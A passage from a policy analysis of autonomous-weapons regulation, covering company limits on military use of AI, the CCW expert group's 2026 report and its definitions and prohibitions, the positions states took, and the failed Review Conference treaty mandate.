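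A company that discovered a breach would have few good options. A lawsuit would depend on secret evidence, and cutting off access during a war is what the Pentagon says it fears. If the September ruling stands, the company could also be excluded from military work. The June memorandum pushes the military to use several suppliers, according to Small Wars Journal, so if one refuses, the work may just go to another.

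A written limit can still be useful because it gives officials a reason to ask before crossing it and gives an employee who sees a breach something definite to report. The Pentagon probably would not have fought so hard over Anthropic's terms if it had expected them to have no effect.

Companies can abandon their limits on military use. In January 2024, Rivera and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta categorically prohibited military applications of their models. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude that year, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A public rule would last longer than a company's policy and bind every supplier equally. The next version of the directive could require senior review for any agent that selects targets, and let cleared inspectors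 from outside the unit using the agent read its logs.

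## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces and a supplier's terms bind only its customers, so neither restrains the Russian crews who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia. Rules for every army would require an agreement between states, which governments have sought mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as those on mines and blinding lasers.

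### The consensus rule and the experts' mandate

States began discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014. Two years later they decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every party can take part, and the group works by consensus, so one determined state can block a decision and the agreed text is limited to what the most reluctant governments will tolerate. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that the group often agrees on wording only late on the last night, and that other much-discussed provisions are dropped because some state will not accept them.

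From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so states could work on the content before deciding whether it would bind them.

The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it over two and a half years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text is not a treaty, as France had reminded the other delegations the day before.

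### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" that are "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target without a human operator stepping in. The attack must also be of a kind that "results in loss of life". The word "capable" settles an argument that ran through the talks, in which some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a system's purpose or primary function. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch said that the group had considered those proposals and not adopted them, and that what matters is what a system can do.

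On that reading, the loitering munition with three modes is a lethal autonomous weapon even when its operator picks every target, because it could attack without an operator. Its crew cannot change that by switching modes. The same munition sold with only the first mode would fall outside the definition.

The definition also has an exclusion that depends on the meaning of "specific group of targets". For the record, In den Bosch defined this as a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they give the system only a class of targets and the system determines which objects belong to it. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a particular column of tanks and any tank of a given model.

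Delegations argued over whether the human choice of target must still hold at the moment of engagement. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to adding a reference to the moment of engagement because a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. That is true when the target stays where it was, but it is less convincing when a tank formation scatters while the drones are on their way, because the software then has to decide which vehicles belonged to the formation.

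The phrase about loss of life could have created a loophole for weapons aimed at equipment. In den Bosch's explanation closes most of it, because any system capable of causing loss of life counts, however it is used. A drone that could kill a radar crew is therefore covered even when it attacks an unmanned radar.

### Sari on networks of sensors and weapons

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the old wording, a component was part of the weapon system only if it had a meaningful link to the weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it.

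In den Bosch said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning in words that all delegations would interpret the same way. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a candidate target, a second may validate it and a third machine may attack it, and each machine's role can change with the circumstances. Nobody can say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The word "capable", read literally, widens the definition further, because it may cover a component that only has the potential to feed into such an attack. A state party to Additional Protocol I might therefore have to put surveillance equipment through a legal review designed for weapons. Sari does not think the breadth is necessarily a mistake, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

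One clear advantage of the broad reading is that it covers an AI agent that chooses targets and the launcher it controls, even if separate offices bought them, once the two together can attack without human intervention. A narrower reading could still cover both but exclude the weather station, for instance by including only components that help to identify, select or engage the target.

### The prohibitions

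The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained three prohibitions on use. Under it, states may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. They may not use any autonomous weapon where the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. They also may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians or civilian objects.

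All three apply existing IHL to autonomous weapons. They could still help a commander or a court, because a lawyer would no longer have to argue from general principles that using an unpredictable swarm near a town is unlawful. But a force that already obeys the law would not have to change anything. The ICRC therefore asked states in August to add its two stricter limits, which ban targeting people and limit targets to objects that are military by nature, but it called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027.

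A fourth provision would have applied before weapons were used. It said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked diluting obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons are diverted to other users.

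### What changed between December and September

The rest of the text covers human judgement and control, precautions throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. The table compares the December draft with later versions. It gives the date of any draft used as evidence, because delegations kept changing the wording until the last evening.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | 2026 text | Change |
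|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" conduct it | States "must", hours before adoption | Stronger wording |
| Changes by machine learning | The system may not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | A clause on mission parameters remained hours before adoption | Core kept |
| Types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | States should limit them so that people can anticipate and control the effects | A measure close to the group's 2023 wording on 3 September | Probably kept |
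| Restriction to military objects | Included | Absent from the July draft | Dropped |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | In the draft on 1 September | Kept at least until then |
| Bias in data, and automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate both as much as possible | Safeguards on bias in the draft on 3 September | Kept at least until then |
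| Predictability and explainability | No explicit requirement | Required in the July draft, absent from the adopted text | Added, then dropped |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Absent from the adopted text | Dropped |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account | Absent from the adopted text | Dropped |

Human Rights Watch reports the last three losses in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and also objects that the text no longer refers to law beyond IHL. It still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

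The limits on targets, time and area are the hardest to trace. The experts had agreed in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. On 3 September, In den Bosch said that one of the control measures was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with some clarification. He was probably referring to these limits. His later summary confirms that the adopted report specifies how to exercise control, but the summary does not list the measures. The December version would also have asked states to limit the *number* of engagements, which matters for a swarm. The word "scale" in the 2023 report can cover that number, but a force could also take it to mean the size of the area.

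The clause on deactivation was always less strict than it sounds. Under the December wording, a munition without a radio link could comply by destroying itself when its time limit expired, even if no one could deactivate it before then. The clause still appears among the measures under discussion in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September.

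Dropping the predictability requirement probably matters most for testing. The July draft would have required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the group on 2 September that these words have separate technical meanings and that a system needs only enough of each to inform human judgement. That is a sensible objection to demanding complete explanations from a neural network. The adopted text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A manufacturer could meet that requirement with a good manual, whereas a reliability requirement would at least have led people to ask how many errors the weapon makes.

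Delegations also disagreed about how realistic simulated tests must be. The December draft called for "realistic simulations", and In den Bosch thought it unclear what would count as one, according to a United Nations transcript. The word "realistic" was missing from the draft on 2 September, when the same delegation asked to restore it. A simulation without fog, jamming or decoys is much cheaper to run but is much weaker evidence of how the weapon would behave in combat.

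### "Control and human judgment"

In December, the central sentence was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. By the last day, delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" clearly describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that software can exercise the control as long as a person made a judgment at some point. Nothing on record shows that states intended this, and In den Bosch presented the phrase as a requirement for complying with the law.

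The United States had objected to the older terms in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US argued that human control is a new term and not a requirement of IHL, and that states understand "meaningful human control" and similar phrases differently. It wanted the group to set out the core rules of IHL in detail, with specific measures that help forces comply. The criticism is partly fair, since the competing standards give different answers for a weapon that nobody supervises. But the US alternative works only if the measures are specific, and several of the more specific ones were dropped.

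Turkey set out the limits of the wording most clearly, in a statement its delegate read into the record on the last day. The delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Where the text uses "must", each state is bound only by its own existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the stronger wording on legal reviews gives it no new treaty duty.

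Turkey is right that a non-binding report cannot create legal obligations. Its interpretation of the clause on mission parameters is more debatable. Turkey understands the clause to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised. Adjusting a route to avoid a storm is harmless, but a drone that protects itself by attacking any radar that tracks it selects targets its commander may never have considered.

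### What the governments wanted next

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report was adopted, shows how differently governments read it. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to use the text immediately as the basis for a treaty, arguing that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support and did not commit to a treaty.

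A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) pressed for negotiating a binding treaty within one year. They argued that the matter is urgent because armies are already using these weapons, and that states need a common standard because the same IHL rule will mean different things to different forces if each government decides alone what counts as control.

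Russia told the meeting that IHL already applies fully and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important for compliance but said that states should choose the form of that control. Under that position, Russia could treat choosing a petrol station as the target before launch as sufficient control, and no other state could cite an agreed rule on human control that Russia had broken. Attacking a civilian petrol station would still be unlawful.

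China supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and would prohibit unacceptable systems while regulating others, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. A weapon must meet all of China's criteria to count as unacceptable. One criterion is that the weapon cannot be stopped once launched, so a manufacturer could escape the ban by adding a way to end the mission.

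*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that Nicole van Rooijen, director of the alliance Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. No party blocked the report, however, so its contents carry more diplomatic weight than a stronger text would have if the main military powers had rejected it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

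The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what the experts would do next. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would probably have been enough if the CCW decided by vote, but it decides by consensus.

The talks failed to produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that they ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American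 and Russian opposition.

Instead, the conference asked the group of experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, a small step beyond the previous mandate, which asked only for elements of one. The conference left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Since the group also works by consensus, the states that prevented a treaty mandate in November can block that recommendation too.

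Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after progress in Geneva had disappointed them. Such a treaty could contain the ICRC's stricter limits, and it might discourage manufacturers in countries that never joined. But it would not bind the United States or Russia without their consent, and Russia has already called discussions in other forums counterproductive. Staying in the CCW keeps the main producers in the negotiations but lets each of them block stricter requirements.

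### The General Assembly and the political declarations

The UN General Assembly is the most obvious alternative because it decides by vote. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. A second followed a year later, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution, which still passed easily. The resolutions are not binding. Their main effect is to show how isolated the objectors are and to prepare a forum where a majority could start treaty negotiations.

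The United States preferred voluntary commitments. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and by late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea but not China or Russia. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems that the Geneva definition would leave out. Under it, states are expected to test their systems, train their users and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

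A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same year. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The document affirms human responsibility and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI, did not endorse it, even though it is voluntary.

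### A threshold in place of a scale

None of these texts makes duties rise step by step with autonomy. The Geneva report comes closest to the Pentagon's approach, with one threshold and a single set of requirements beyond it. A munition whose operator can veto an attack and one that flies without contact with its operator can both attack without human intervention, so the same requirements apply to both, though, as with the Pentagon's checklist, they are harder to meet for the second. China's two tiers would add a second threshold, but few weapons would cross it.

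The 2023 declaration instead asks senior officials to oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", whether or not a human approves each action. This provision would cover a program that recommended a thousand targets a day, although the program is not a weapon and would meet the Geneva definition only if its output could trigger attacks without a human.

The Geneva threshold also excludes the loitering munition sold with only its first mode, even if its operator approves a vehicle every 15 seconds. IHL still applies to each attack. But the December draft's measures against automation bias concerned lethal autonomous weapons, so they would not have covered this operator, who may need them most.
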